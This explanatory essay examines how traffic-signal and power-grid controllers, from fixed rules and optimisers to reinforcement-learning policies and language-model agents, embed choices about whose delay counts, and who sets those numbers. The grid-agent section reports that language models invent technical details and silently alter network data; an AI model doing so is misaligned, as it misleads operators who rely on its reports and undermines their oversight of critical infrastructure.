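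If 20 people are also waiting to cross on foot, another 24 seconds of waiting adds 480 person-seconds of delay. But if no sensor detects them, the controller counts zero pedestrians and calculates no added delay for them. Giving pedestrians more weight doesn't help, because even a weight of 100 is multiplied by zero. A press of the push button indicates that at least one person is waiting, but not how many.

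TRL worked around this by measuring how soon somebody presses the button again after a walk signal ends. A quick press suggests a busy crossing. The measure gives only a long-run average. Jackman and Hutt point out that an authority would also need to consider people who give up and cross on red. Those people may have the strongest complaint, but a count of users who waited for the walk signal would leave them out.

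Buying sensors is also a value choice, and it takes effect before any weight does. It probably gets less public attention than a new bus lane because it looks like an equipment purchase.

### The max-pressure rule

Researchers have studied a simpler kind of optimiser that needs no central computer and no forecast. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, trace it to a method for routing messages through radio networks, which traffic researchers adapted to junctions in 2012 and 2013. At regular intervals the controller makes two calculations:

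weight of a movement = vehicles waiting to make it − vehicles queuing on the roads it feeds

pressure of a phase = sum, over its movements, of weight × the rate at which vehicles can flow

If a road feeds several queues, the first formula weights each queue by the share of the road's traffic that joins it. The phase with the highest pressure gets the green light until the next decision.

Suppose 12 cars on a main road are waiting to enter a stretch that already holds 9, and 5 cars on a side street are waiting to enter an empty road. Subtracting the cars ahead from the cars waiting gives the main road a weight of 3 and the side street a weight of 5. If both roads flow at the same rate, the side street goes first, because sending the main road's cars forward would mostly lengthen the next queue. If the main road has two lanes and flows at twice the rate, its pressure (weight times flow rate)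 is 6, against 5 for the side street, and it goes first.

The max-pressure rule is attractive because it has a mathematical guarantee. If any way of timing the signals could keep the average queues in the network from growing without limit, max-pressure will too, without knowing the demand in advance. The proof shows that whenever the queues become long, the rule makes the sum of their squares fall on average.

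The proof assumes that every turning movement has its own queue, that the share of drivers making each turn stays constant, that a vehicle leaving one queue instantly joins the next, and that every road can hold an unlimited number of vehicles. In practice, drivers turning left often share a lane with drivers going straight on, and roads fill up and block the junctions behind them. Later versions of the rule relax some of these assumptions, but not always with a proof that the guarantee still holds.

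Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers average queues, not how long any one person waits. A single car on a side street has a weight of 1, which rises if more cars queue behind it. If the main road's pressure is higher at every decision, that car never gets a green, and the guarantee still holds because a queue of one car isn't growing.

One way to keep a lone driver from waiting too long is to run the phases in a fixed order with a minimum green for each. Another is to cap the time between greens for any phase, and a third is to count accumulated delay, so that the driver gets more priority the longer they wait. According to Al Asif and colleagues, running the phases in no fixed order generally gives the lowest average delay. Protecting the lone driver therefore delays everyone else a little, which most people would probably accept.

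One version of the rule also counts people, multiplying each movement's weight by the average number of people per vehicle. If the roads ahead are empty and flow at equal rates, the 12 cars score 12 × 1.33 = 16 and the bus scores 1 × 40 = 40, so the bus goes first. Another version adds pedestrian queues to the pressure. So many people can cross at once that these queues would otherwise dominate, so somebody has to choose a number between 0 and 1 to multiply them by.

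A version for roads with cycle lanes multiplies the bicycle term by 0.22. To stop the queue from overflowing, it drops bicycles from the calculation when motor vehicles fill more than 85% of the road's queuing space. Cyclists are therefore given no weight when the junction is most congested.

Most of the evidence for max-pressure comes from simulation. In one of the few street trials, a version based on travel times reduced those times by 4% compared with a well-optimised fixed plan. A related method that used crowdsourced traffic data generally reduced delays at seven junctions in India and Indonesia. Other researchers train signals by reinforcement learning, and they also have to decide what to count.

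### Pittsburgh: complaints from the kerb

Surtrac, an optimiser from Carnegie Mellon University, has controlled some of Pittsburgh's signals since 2012. The computer at each junction compares possible schedules for the approaching traffic, adjusts the timing every second and sends its plans to the computers at neighbouring junctions. Best Practice AI, a site that collects case studies, reports that the pilot at nine junctions reduced travel times by 25% and waiting times by 40%. Stevanovic, who directs a traffic laboratory at Florida Atlantic University, told Smart Cities Dive that the system needed testing at at least half a dozen more sites with different traffic patterns.

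Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* reports that pedestrians and cyclists noticed longer waits at corners while cars idled less, and attributes this to cameras trained mainly on vehicles. This is the same problem as the zero count in the earlier example. Mobility Lab, a transport research group, also mentions early reports from people who felt stranded at signals optimised for cars. In The Pitt News' *Traffic signals get smart*, a volunteer for the cycling group BikePGH complained about the walk buttons. A city engineer told TribLive, a local news site, that pedestrians near Bakery Square had found the timing of the walk lights confusing and that the city had to adjust it.

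None of these accounts measures how much longer pedestrians waited, but they are consistent with one another and with what one would expect from a system that mostly detects vehicles. A before-and-after count at a few crossings would have resolved the question with little effort.

Pittsburgh later asked for an upgrade. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0*, new coordination between traffic and walk signals will "significantly increase pedestrian crossing time". The team was reinstalling the system in April 2020, about eight years after the pilot began. In 2022 the city planned to extend Surtrac to nearly 150 junctions along eight corridors, partly to reduce the time buses spend idling, according to Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022).

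The university's researchers designed the optimiser, and the university runs it on the city's signals under an agreement with the city. A neighbourhood development group in East Liberty, where the pilot took place, had welcomed the demonstration, but this did not mean it agreed that cars should count for more than pedestrians. It is unclear whether the city or the university published any weights, and the complaints suggest that pedestrians learned about the priorities from having to wait.

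### London: crossings that stay green for pedestrians

At an ordinary crossing, the signal stays green for drivers until a pedestrian presses a button. In 2021 Transport for London reversed this at 18 crossings, where the signal stays green for pedestrians until a detector registers an approaching vehicle. If detection fails under this simple fixed-rule controller, a driver is left waiting instead of a pedestrian.

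During the trial, the average crossing showed green to pedestrians for an extra 56 minutes a day, according to Future Transport News' *Pedestrian priority traffic signals successful in London*. Pedestrians at the average crossing saved a combined 1.3 hours, apparently per day. If 1,000 people used the crossing, that would be under five seconds each. City A.M.'s *Data shows success of TfL's 'pedestrian priority' trial* gives the total as 1.5 hours and reports that compliance with the signals rose by 13%. Part of that rise may have come from the longer green time, which left pedestrians fewer chances to cross on red.

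Transport for London (TfL) reported virtually no effect on traffic, which is plausible because the extra green time amounts to less than 4% of the day and comes mostly from gaps in which no vehicle was approaching. TfL also chose sites with many pedestrians and little traffic. The trial shows that London had been making pedestrians wait unnecessarily at these crossings, but not what would happen if pedestrians took time that drivers wanted. The London blogger diamond geezer (2022) doubted even TfL's limited claim, writing that the announcement went against personal observation.

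The public could follow how this priority came about. It began with the mayor's transport strategy, and JCT Consultancy traces the trial to TfL's July 2018 walking action plan, which promised such signals at ten locations. Anyone can also check the rule by standing at a crossing and seeing whether the green figure is lit when no traffic is coming. *TfL adds more green by default pedestrian crossings* (Ames, 2025) reports that TfL was still adding these crossings in March 2025.

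### London's replacement for SCOOT

London is also replacing SCOOT with FUSION, an optimiser TfL developed with Yunex Traffic. According to Stone's *Next-gen adaptive traffic management*, SCOOT was "designed and built around the car" and can't distinguish well between types of road user. FUSION can use data on vehicle class, bicycles and pedestrians, and it forecasts demand five to ten minutes ahead. But it can also run on the detectors already in the road, and at junctions where TfL adds no other source of data, it may detect pedestrians little better than SCOOT did.

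The developers first tested FUSION at 11 sites in London. They wanted to replace the degree of saturation, which they considered too centred on vehicles, with a set of performance indicators for controlling the signals. The team found out only by running the system on the street that these indicators made cycles longer when traffic was light, which lengthened everyone's wait. They then switched to measuring unused green time.

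In a later trial in Hampshire, FUSION shortened journeys by 3 to 14% compared with SCOOT, according to results that Yunex's product lead presented and Intertraffic reported. Transport for London (TfL) expects journey times to improve by 5 to 14% (*London on the move*, 2026). However, Traffic Technology Today describes the same programme as reducing delays by up to 14%, a much smaller gain. On a 20-minute trip that includes 5 minutes of delay, a 14% shorter journey saves 2 minutes 48 seconds, while 14% less delay saves 42 seconds. TfL should say which measure it means, and for which road users, before anyone judges the result.

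TfL planned to have FUSION at 500 sites by the end of March 2026 and at 4,350 by March 2031. Its strategy also sets travel priorities for each part of the city, putting walking, cycling and buses first in central London and adding reliable routes for freight in outer London. Londoners can read this and hold the mayor to it at an election. But the strategy gives no numbers, so a resident can't tell how much delay to drivers TfL will accept to save a pedestrian a minute, or whether a particular junction follows the policy.

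### Dutch signals that recognise chosen groups

In the Netherlands, the national ministry, regional governments and companies set up a partnership called Talking Traffic in 2016. ITS International's *Dutch government and businesses invest smart traffic solutions* puts their joint investment at €90 million up to 2020. The partnership's traffic signals exchange messages with vehicles, and road authorities can use them to give priority to chosen groups. *Prioriteitsverlening voor openbaar vervoer via intelligente verkeersregelinstallaties (iVRI's)* (2023), by DOVA, a body of Dutch public transport authorities, gives public transport, emergency services, freight and groups of cyclists as examples.

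Different places give priority to different road users. CROW's *Voorbeelden van beleidsmatige inzet van iVRI's*, a collection of policy examples, reports that the municipality of Wassenaar chose to prioritise cyclists, pedestrians, public transport and emergency services, in line with its published agenda for 2030. Around the port of Terneuzen, the signals also serve a freight corridor. Stopping a truck at a red light wastes fuel and adds noise, so giving trucks priority on a route away from homes can benefit residents as well as hauliers. The consultancy Movares' *Betere doorstroming met intelligente verkeersregelinstallaties* describes a study in Utrecht that aimed to draw trucks onto preferred roads and away from dense neighbourhoods.

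Gemeente Eindhoven's *Nota Verkeerslichten 2024* (2024) sets out a separate level of ambition for emergency services, public transport, cars, bicycles, pedestrians and freight, and has a section on how to rank them. Residents who object to the ranking can cite the document when they complain to the council, an option that people did not have with SCOOT's trade secrets or Pittsburgh's walk buttons.

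There is much less evidence about the Dutch programme's results. A pilot in the province of Noord-Holland involved 25 buses and two junctions, and Provincie Noord-Holland says the aim was to get the priority messages working. That is a sensible first test, but it can't show how much time bus passengers gained or which road users lost time.

Connected signals also bring back the problem of unequal detection. Privacy Company, which assessed the system's handling of personal data, explains that road users have to share their location through a supplier. Emergency services and bus companies can arrange this for whole fleets, while individuals have to use a connected app. An ordinary detector at the stop line may still register a cyclist without the app, but the signal can't detect that cyclist in advance, as it can a connected bus. Even if a council ranks cyclists first, those who choose not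 to share their location will benefit less.

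## Learned controllers and language-model agents

Engineers wrote the rule or formula behind almost every controller described so far. Someone who obtained SCOOT's formula could, with some effort, work out why a particular light stayed red. A learned controller has only a long list of numbers from training, so its engineers may have to watch what it does to discover some of its priorities.

### Reinforcement learning step by step

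Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) defines its main terms. The state is the situation at one moment, such as the queue on each road and which light is green. An action is something the controller can do, such as switching the green light to another road. The reward is a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

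To train a traffic signal, engineers usually start with a simulated junction. The software receives the state and at first picks actions more or less at random. After each action, the simulator moves the traffic forward by, say, 15 seconds and calculates the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's numbers to make actions with better results more likely. After hundreds of simulated rush hours, the engineers can install the policy at a real junction.

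Real controllers seldom receive the full state. They receive only sensor data, so pedestrians the sensors don't detect are missing from the controller's input and usually from the reward.

### A priority that nobody wrote down

Suppose the reward is minus the total number of queuing cars, counted every 15 seconds. In each interval, ten cars arrive on the main road and up to twelve can leave if its light is green, so no queue forms while it stays green. One car is waiting on the side street.

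If the side street gets the next interval, that car leaves, but ten cars build up on the main road. Over the next five intervals, their queue shrinks from 10 to 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, for a total penalty of 30. If the main road stays green, the penalty is only 1 per interval, for the car waiting on the side street.

Training normally discounts future penalties, so with a discount factor of 0.95, each interval counts 5% less than the one before. Leaving the lone car at the red light forever adds up to a penalty of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20, while letting it go carries a penalty of about 28. The best-scoring policy therefore keeps the driver waiting for as long as the main road stays this busy. If a second car pulls up behind, the penalty for waiting doubles to 40, and the policy gives both cars a green light.

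The controller leaves a lone driver waiting because of the reward, the traffic and the discount factor, without an explicit rule to do so. Few people would think of the discount factor as a question of fairness to side streets, but with a factor of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the car there is 100, and the car gets a green light immediately.

Engineers can add a fairness term to the reward. Riehl and colleagues describe earlier learned controllers that used the longest delay or the variation in waiting times. A penalty for the longest delay grows while a lone driver waits, so the controller eventually earns a better reward by giving that driver a green light. A penalty for variation is riskier on its own, because the controller can also reduce it by making everyone wait equally long.

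A hard limit, such as a two-minute maximum for red lights, applies whatever policy the controller learned in training. But the policy may still make a lone driver wait the full two minutes every time.

### Counting people on a Melbourne street

Few researchers reward learned traffic-signal controllers for serving pedestrians. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several junctions and found only two that included pedestrians in the reward. The other 42 used vehicle queues, waiting times, speeds and similar measures.

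The team then trained its own controller in a simulation of three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. The state includes how many people are in each vehicle and how many are waiting at each crossing. The controller chooses a total length for the next two phases, between 30 and 70 seconds, and how each junction divides the green time between them. The reward is minus the number of people delayed, which includes everyone in a vehicle moving at less than 5 km/h and everyone waiting to cross. Each person has a weight of 1.

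| Controller | Off-peak delay per vehicle | Off-peak wait per pedestrian | Rush-hour delay per vehicle | Rush-hour wait per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing based on traffic volumes | 166 s | 317 s | 311 s | 304 s |
| Fixed timing coordinated between junctions | 140 s | 316 s | 258 s | 309 s |
| CMRM, an earlier learned controller | 156 s | 46 s | 238 s | 57 s |
| The new controller | 98 s | 77 s | 134 s | 72 s |

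The new controller had the lowest total delay per person, 37% below the first fixed plan in both periods and about 12% below the best earlier learned method. However, an average wait of five minutes to cross would span several ordinary signal cycles, so the simulated fixed plans were probably unusually bad for pedestrians, which makes every learned controller in the comparison look better.

Compared with CMRM, the new controller saved the average vehicle 58 seconds off-peak but delayed the average pedestrian by a further 31 seconds. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues think this happened because far more people were in vehicles than on foot, so giving each person equal weight still favoured vehicles. Equal weighting is defensible, but it means that pedestrians lose out at every junction where they are outnumbered.

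A city that wanted to put pedestrians first could raise their weight in a learned controller's reward. Engineers would then generally have to train the controller again and test the new policy from the start. With an optimiser like SCOOT, a new weight can take effect at the next calculation.

### Repair crews after a hurricane

Learned control of power grids is still largely confined to simulators, and few experiments report which groups gain or lose. One exception is *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), which studies the order of repairs in the days after a storm. According to the paper, utilities generally start where they can restore a lot of demand quickly, but a plan that scores well on total demand restored can still share the burden unfairly.

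Officials in Tallahassee, Florida, often use the number of repair requests from each area to decide where to restore power first. In *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the city's records from 2018, when Hurricane Michael struck. Areas that sent ten requests or fewer had outages 34% longer than other areas, and outages tended to last longer where incomes were lower. The researchers attribute the low number of requests to low awareness of how to report an outage. Some areas may also have sent few requests because few homes there had lost power, which would be a better reason to leave them until later.

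The learned controller picks the next area for a repair crew to visit. Its reward is the negative of the average outage length across 55 areas, and the software calculates it only after power is back everywhere. A separate term limits the gap between income groups, which is roughly the average number of hours by which one group's outages would have to change to match another's.

The controller also needs a forecast of how long each repair will take. Forecasts were less reliable for poorer areas, and reinforcement learning tends to favour options with more certain results, so the controller could have left those areas until last even without using income data. Jiang and colleagues therefore adjusted the forecast ranges separately for each income group, aiming for each group's ranges to contain the true repair time in 90% of cases.

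| Order of repairs in the simulation | Average outage | Largest gap between income groups |
|---|---|---|
| The actual order in 2018 | 57.5 hours | 17.3 hours |
| Nearest area first | 53.3 hours | 16.4 hours |
| Conventional route planning | 49.3 hours | 11.4 hours |
| Best earlier learned method | 47.5 hours | 10.1 hours |
| New learned method | 45.8 hours | 8.7 hours |

Fairness and speed improved together, so the old order was probably just inefficient. Conventional route planning, with no fairness term, achieved more than two-thirds of the reduction in the gap. A city without the money or staff for a learned controller could get much of the benefit from an ordinary optimiser.

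The researchers set the limit on the gap at 8, but the gap averaged 8.7 under the new method. Training enforces the limit through a penalty that increases when the policy exceeds it, which does not guarantee that the finished policy will comply. A council that approved "a gap of no more than eight hours" would need to check the results as well as the setting.

### Learned speed limits near Nashville

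The Melbourne and Tallahassee results come from simulations, but learned controllers have set real speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, since 8 March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* that the system has 67 controllers along 17 miles of road and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months.

Every 30 seconds, each controller chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. It bases the choice on traffic speeds and densities from nearby sensors and on the limit chosen for the next sign down the road. The reward penalises high limits in congested traffic. It favours gradual slowing before a queue and high limits when the road is clear.

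Conventional code restricts and corrects these choices before they reach the signs. For example, it prevents a drop of more than 10 miles per hour between consecutive signs and enforces the legal maximum. The traffic centre also required speed limits to stay close to actual speeds so that staff could explain them to drivers, and accepted that this rules out some more ambitious ways of smoothing traffic.

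In the reported results, the policy's choices went unchanged up to 98% of the time, excluding signs with a legal maximum below 70. Across all signs, the rate was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Training had assumed that every sign could show 70, so on a clear road the policy kept choosing 70 where the law allowed only 55 or 65. The mistake did no harm because somebody had written the legal limits into the code separately, and the code corrected those choices.

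The learned system gave drivers correct warnings of slow traffic 14% more often than the rule-based system it replaced and responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay. Crashes fell by 26% after variable limits were introduced, but this early before-and-after comparison does not isolate the contribution of learning. The study does not compare effects on different groups of road users.

### Language-model agents in grid work

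Agents that work on power grids mostly read requests, procedures and records, and pass the calculations to conventional software. In a small example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a user asks an agent to check a standard 14-point test grid for voltage problems. The agent's language model chooses one tool to load the grid, a second to calculate the power flows with an established equation solver, and a third to list voltages more than 5% above or below normal. It then writes an answer reporting three voltages that are too high.

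This division of labour makes sense because general-purpose models are unreliable at the technical part. *PFAgent* (2026) warns that they invent technical details and silently alter network data, even when writing code for simple studies. If the model changes a line's capacity before calling the solver, the solver will base its answer on the wrong capacity because it can't detect the change.

Planning tools follow the same pattern. In FERC's slide deck *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a planner states a goal in plain English, an agent builds the study cases and runs the simulators, the software logs every step, and people make the decision. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) notes that agent software can also require approval before it acts. *Grid-Mind* (2026) uses an agent to assess whether new projects can connect to the grid, and describes agents for power-system operations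 as still at an early stage.

Control rooms have begun to use language models anyway. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR, presents an assistant that helps operators interpret data and models. CAISO uses agents daily to review outage requests. When the project was at the pilot stage, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, two CAISO staff members, wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the software would look for anomalies in new requests, identify the lines and areas affected, and recommend next steps to the operators.

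Khuhro reports that the live system has one agent for the nightly report, another that answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third that monitors critical outages throughout the day. None of them operates equipment. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, but missing a dangerous outage is a more serious risk because nothing prompts the reviewer to look. Khuhro's answer is to compare the agents' results with those of conventional methods and to keep people in the process.

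Speed also limits what these agents can do. CAISO's agents take about a second per outage request, which is fast for a review, but a fast-trip device cuts power to a line in less time. Language models are therefore much better suited to planning and advice than to doing the work of relays.

### A language model at the traffic lights

Traffic signals leave more time for each decision. A controller that decides every 15 seconds can wait a second or two for a sufficiently small language model to respond. *DGLight* (2026) says real-time signal control typically needs smaller models or designs that use compact parts. *CoLLMLight* avoids the delay by running its slower reasoning separately and storing the resulting guidance for the next decision.

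Fixed timetables are still the most common method of controlling traffic signals in practice, according to *Chat2SPaT* (2025). The paper presents a tool that helps engineers manage timing plans by describing them in a chat. The language model helps with the plans, but the signal still follows fixed rules.

A language model controls traffic lights in at least one city. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model runs ten junctions in China that serve more than 55,000 drivers a day. The model reads a text description of the traffic, any incidents and messages from neighbouring junctions, then chooses which movements get a green light. It can choose only from a fixed set of signal phases without conflicting movements, so a bad choice can make the wrong drivers wait but can't send two streams of traffic into each other.

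Zou and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first rewarded it for matching human traffic experts' choices in 3,000 situations, then trained it in a simulated network with a reward based on queues and waiting times. The second stage carries the same risk as the queue reward in the lone-driver example.

Over six weeks, the average queue was 9% shorter than under manual control and the longest queue was 4% shorter. Staff also spent about 75% less time on the signals. These are useful gains, but manual control is a weak baseline. In the team's simulations, the model reduced average journey times by only 1.5 to 7% compared with max-pressure, which needs no training.

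Some of the researchers work for PCITECH, a technology company. The researchers withhold the city's name for privacy, so outsiders can't check the results with the city. They also say that restricted access kept them from studying, on a large scale, drivers' reactions or instability caused by fabricated output from the model. They measured queues of vehicles, so the effect on pedestrians is unknown.

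Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports that a much larger deployment, an AI model at 360 junctions, has raised average vehicle speeds by 12.9%. Police say the model learned from front-line officers and signal experts. It is unclear whether it is a language model and how far it acts without an officer's approval. Average vehicle speed does not measure how long people wait to cross the road.

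### Crises unlike the training data

Learned controllers can do badly on roads they weren't trained on, even on an ordinary day. Zou and colleagues trained five existing reinforcement-learning methods on one simulated network and tested them on traffic data from other places. In one test based on the city of Jinan, the average journey took 453 seconds with a fixed timetable and 274 seconds with max-pressure. Three of the five learned controllers were slower than the fixed timetable, and the worst took 663 seconds. The learned methods overtook the traditional ones only after the researchers retrained them for each place, which is not possible for a crisis that has not happened before.

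Such results support bounded autonomy, in which a controller acts alone only within limits that people set. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for it in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They say that AI handles the kinds of variation found in its data but may behave unpredictably in a new situation. They would allow full automation where people are too slow, as in balancing a grid within milliseconds, if engineers had built in safeguards. Restoring service would need a person's approval, and people would set the goals and limits in a major crisis. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it with an experiment.

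Bounded autonomy depends on detecting when conditions have changed. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a safety standard under which engineers define the conditions a system is designed for, detect when it is operating outside them, and switch it to a safe fallback. Detection can be the hardest part. During the Texas storm, the grid's frequency could show that generation was short, but not that the feeders being cut supplied gas sites.

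Defenders of learned control can reply that fixed rules also fail in a crisis. Britain's relays probably cut off local generation along with demand in 2019, and load shedding in Spain and Portugal could not correct the high voltage. In simulations by Zou and colleagues, emergency vehicles waited an average of 22 seconds under max-pressure and 8 seconds under the language model. For 200 written incidents, such as crashes, the model chose the same action as traffic managers 85% of the time, and a much larger general-purpose model did so 93% of the time. Human operators can fail too, because stress and too much information impair judgement, as Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge.

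Age does not make a fixed rule safe, but engineers can usually trace its failure to a setting and correct it, as SP Distribution did with its relays. Correcting a learned policy may mean retraining it, which can change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well. An 85% match is too low for a controller that decides alone whether to cut off a district, though it is promising for a system that only gives advice.

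One compromise is to use a language model only in unusual cases. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) adds one to conventional signal control to handle unforeseen incidents. This limits how often the model acts, but its mistakes are hardest to predict in such cases.

For now, learned control is best used where mistakes do little harm and simple code can block the worst actions, as with the Nashville signs. Load shedding meets neither condition. A controller could stay within a limit on the megawatts cut and still disconnect the wrong feeders.

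### Controllers that work against each other

Several controllers can each do their own job well and still produce a bad result together. Mussi and colleagues point out that when many learned controllers share a system, each one's reward depends on the policies of all the others.

Suppose a busy road has a junction at each end, and each controller's reward counts only the queue at its own junction. Each controller can hold traffic back or release it towards the other junction.

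| | Junction B holds traffic | Junction B releases traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Junction A holds traffic** | 10 cars queue at A, 10 at B | 20 at A, 5 at B |
| **Junction A releases traffic** | 5 at A, 20 at B | 15 at A, 15 at B |

A has a shorter queue if it releases traffic, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release it, and 30 cars queue instead of 20. An engineer who tested either controller alone would find it doing exactly what it was rewarded for.

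One remedy is a shared reward, like the one in the Melbourne experiment, which counts delayed people at all three junctions. But a shared reward can make people at one junction wait so that the rest of the network does better, which is the lone driver's problem on a larger scale. Communication can also help. Each Nashville controller receives its neighbour's choice, and Zou and colleagues found that messages between junctions were critical for coordination.

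Power grid devices that each serve their own owner can also harm the wider system, even without learned controllers. In the Iberian blackout, each device that protected its own generator made things worse for the rest. Home batteries could cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose forty homes share a transformer that can carry 150 kilowatts. If every battery starts charging at 5 kilowatts when the price drops at midnight, each household saves money, but together they draw 200 kilowatts and overload the transformer. The network company could prevent this with flexible limits like those for solar exports, but it would then have to decide whose battery charges first.

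Al-Refai and colleagues warn that a minor error can spread among language-model agents when one agent's output becomes another's input. If one agent misreads the date of an outage, for example, the next may calculate spare capacity for the wrong day. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the pilot's developers planned to test each agent separately, then run them in parallel and integrate them gradually. The later stages matter most for catching this kind of error, because an agent that passes every test with correct inputs may still accept a wrong input from another agent.

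## Who sets the numbers, and what human operators still decide

Several people and organisations usually shape a controller's numbers before it runs. A legislature may set a broad rule, as Texas did when it required utilities to be able to curtail large new customers. A regulator approves the standards or market rules that put the legislature's rule into effect. The utility or city chooses a policy, such as giving buses priority, and often buys software in which the vendor's formula already defines delay. An engineer enters the settings for each feeder or junction, and an operator may change them or step in during an emergency. For a learned controller, engineers write a reward, and a training process uses it to produce the control policy that runs on the street.

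Decisions late in this chain can undo earlier ones. CAISO's penalty prices, for example, gave wheel-throughs a priority that was missing from the market rules FERC had approved. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a similar case in the Netherlands, where designers built one reading of the law on students' travel expenses into the student finance software and a court rejected that reading. Students can take their individual decisions to court, but a household that loses power when a relay opens receives no decision that it could appeal.

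### The deciders in ten cases

The table lists the number or rule that most directly determined who lost out in each case, and when the public got a chance to examine it.

| Case | Controller | Decisive number or rule | Who set it | Public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E's fast-trip settings | Fixed rule | Device sensitivity and the fire rating that turns the settings on | PG&E | After the first outages |
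| Britain's low-frequency relays | Fixed rule | Frequency at which each block disconnects | The industry's technical rules; network companies chose the feeders | After the 2019 outage |
| Texas blackouts of 2021 | Staff switching feeders | Exemptions on the feeder lists | Network companies | After the blackouts |
| New data centres in Texas | Staff and switches | Connection date after which the duty applies | The legislature | Before |
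| CAISO's market software | Optimiser | Penalty prices | CAISO | After the 2020 blackouts |
| SCOOT | Optimiser | How delays and stops count | The developer; cities can add weights | Never in full, because the formula is secret |
| Surtrac in Pittsburgh | Optimiser | Which road users the system detects and counts | University researchers and the city | After, through complaints |
| London's green-for-pedestrians crossings | Fixed rule | Who gets the green by default | Transport for London, under the mayor's strategy | Before |
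| Nashville's speed signs | Learned, with fixed limits | The reward | Researchers, then training | None known for the reward |
| Ten junctions in China | Language model | The reward and the experts' example choices | Researchers, then training | None known |

Only two of the ten cases received scrutiny before operation began, and five received it after people had lost power or complained. The cases are not a representative sample, because blackouts and complaints produce the documents that make a case easy to study. In both cases scrutinized beforehand, an elected legislature or mayor had made the policy and put it in terms that a non-engineer could follow.

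### Where discretion goes

Discretion is the freedom to choose between outcomes that the rules allow. Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion from front-line officials to the people who design the system, who make their choices earlier. This is the opposite of what we would expect if value choices are moving from planning into operation, because discretion should then move towards the moment when the controller acts.

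Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let the driver off with a warning. If the officer issued a fine and the driver didn't pay it, a prosecutor and then a judge could consider the circumstances. Cameras and a central computer then replaced most of this process. The computer sent out a fixed fine for each level of speeding, and a prosecutor could no longer reduce it, even if a road sign had been missing. The people who wrote the law and the software had decided in advance which circumstances would count.

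*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that the shift later went further. Programmers at the Dutch fines agency had begun to propose their own changes to the system, though managers still had to approve them, and data analysts were helping to decide which tax returns deserved a closer check.

This argument only partly fits grids and roads. It concerns large agencies that apply if-then rules to individual cases, and Bovens and Zouridis say that a law is harder to automate when it requires an official to weigh several interests. An optimiser does this weighing with numbers. Many controllers also never replaced an official, such as those that disconnect a power line when a branch falls on it.

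Bovens and Zouridis are right about controllers that only execute a fixed setting. The engineers who set a British relay to open at 48.8 hertz could know in advance which feeders it would disconnect. Accidents determine whether the frequency falls that low, but they involve no judgement about whose power matters more.

People set an optimiser's weights but may not realise what they have chosen. CAISO's staff set the penalty prices that made its software accept imports the lines could not carry, and presumably none of them wanted that result. They could have found the problem beforehand with the kind of simulation they ran later. The judgement and the responsibility therefore lie with the people who set the weights, as Bovens and Zouridis would expect, although people learn who loses only once the system is running.

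A learned controller can apply a priority that no designer chose, such as leaving a lone driver at a red light for as long as the main road stays busy. If engineers freeze the policy after training, the priority is set before the controller goes into operation, but by an automated search rather than by anyone's decision. The engineers are still responsible for choosing the reward and accepting the test results.

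*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that language models carry values from their training and their developers' design decisions, which users did not choose. A utility that asks a language-model agent to rank maintenance requests may get a ranking based on priorities that nobody at the utility or the AI company considered for that purpose.

The claim that value choices are increasingly made during operation is strongest for systems that keep learning while they run. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that such systems make policy repeatedly as they adapt, as well as when they are designed. But most of the equipment described so far still runs on fixed rules and optimisers, so for now discretion has mostly moved to whoever sets their parameters.

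Operational staff also keep some discretion, but it becomes harder to see. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in automated agencies could still interpret cases, but that the technology concealed this discretion. Grid companies' staff have similar discretion when they decide whether a meter belongs to a critical customer. In Texas in 2021, those clerical decisions helped determine which gas sites kept their power.

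### Policy choices inside a purchase

Public bodies often buy a controller without discussing the value choices built into it. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that US agencies buy machine-learning systems much as they buy other goods, under rules designed to protect price competition and fairness between bidders. In general, only a losing bidder can challenge the contract. An agency that set the same policy by regulation would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes the same arrangement in US cities, where the rules for buying school buses typically cover AI too.

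Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of software that the US Department of Agriculture used to detect food-stamp fraud. In 2002 the department disqualified several shops that served East African Muslim communities, citing large purchases made minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. But these customers often shopped in small groups, bought more on fewer trips because they lacked transport, and ordered meat by the dollar. Applying one model of normal shopping to everybody was a policy choice, even though it looked technical. Engineers make a similar choice when they assume one walking speed for everyone who uses a crossing.

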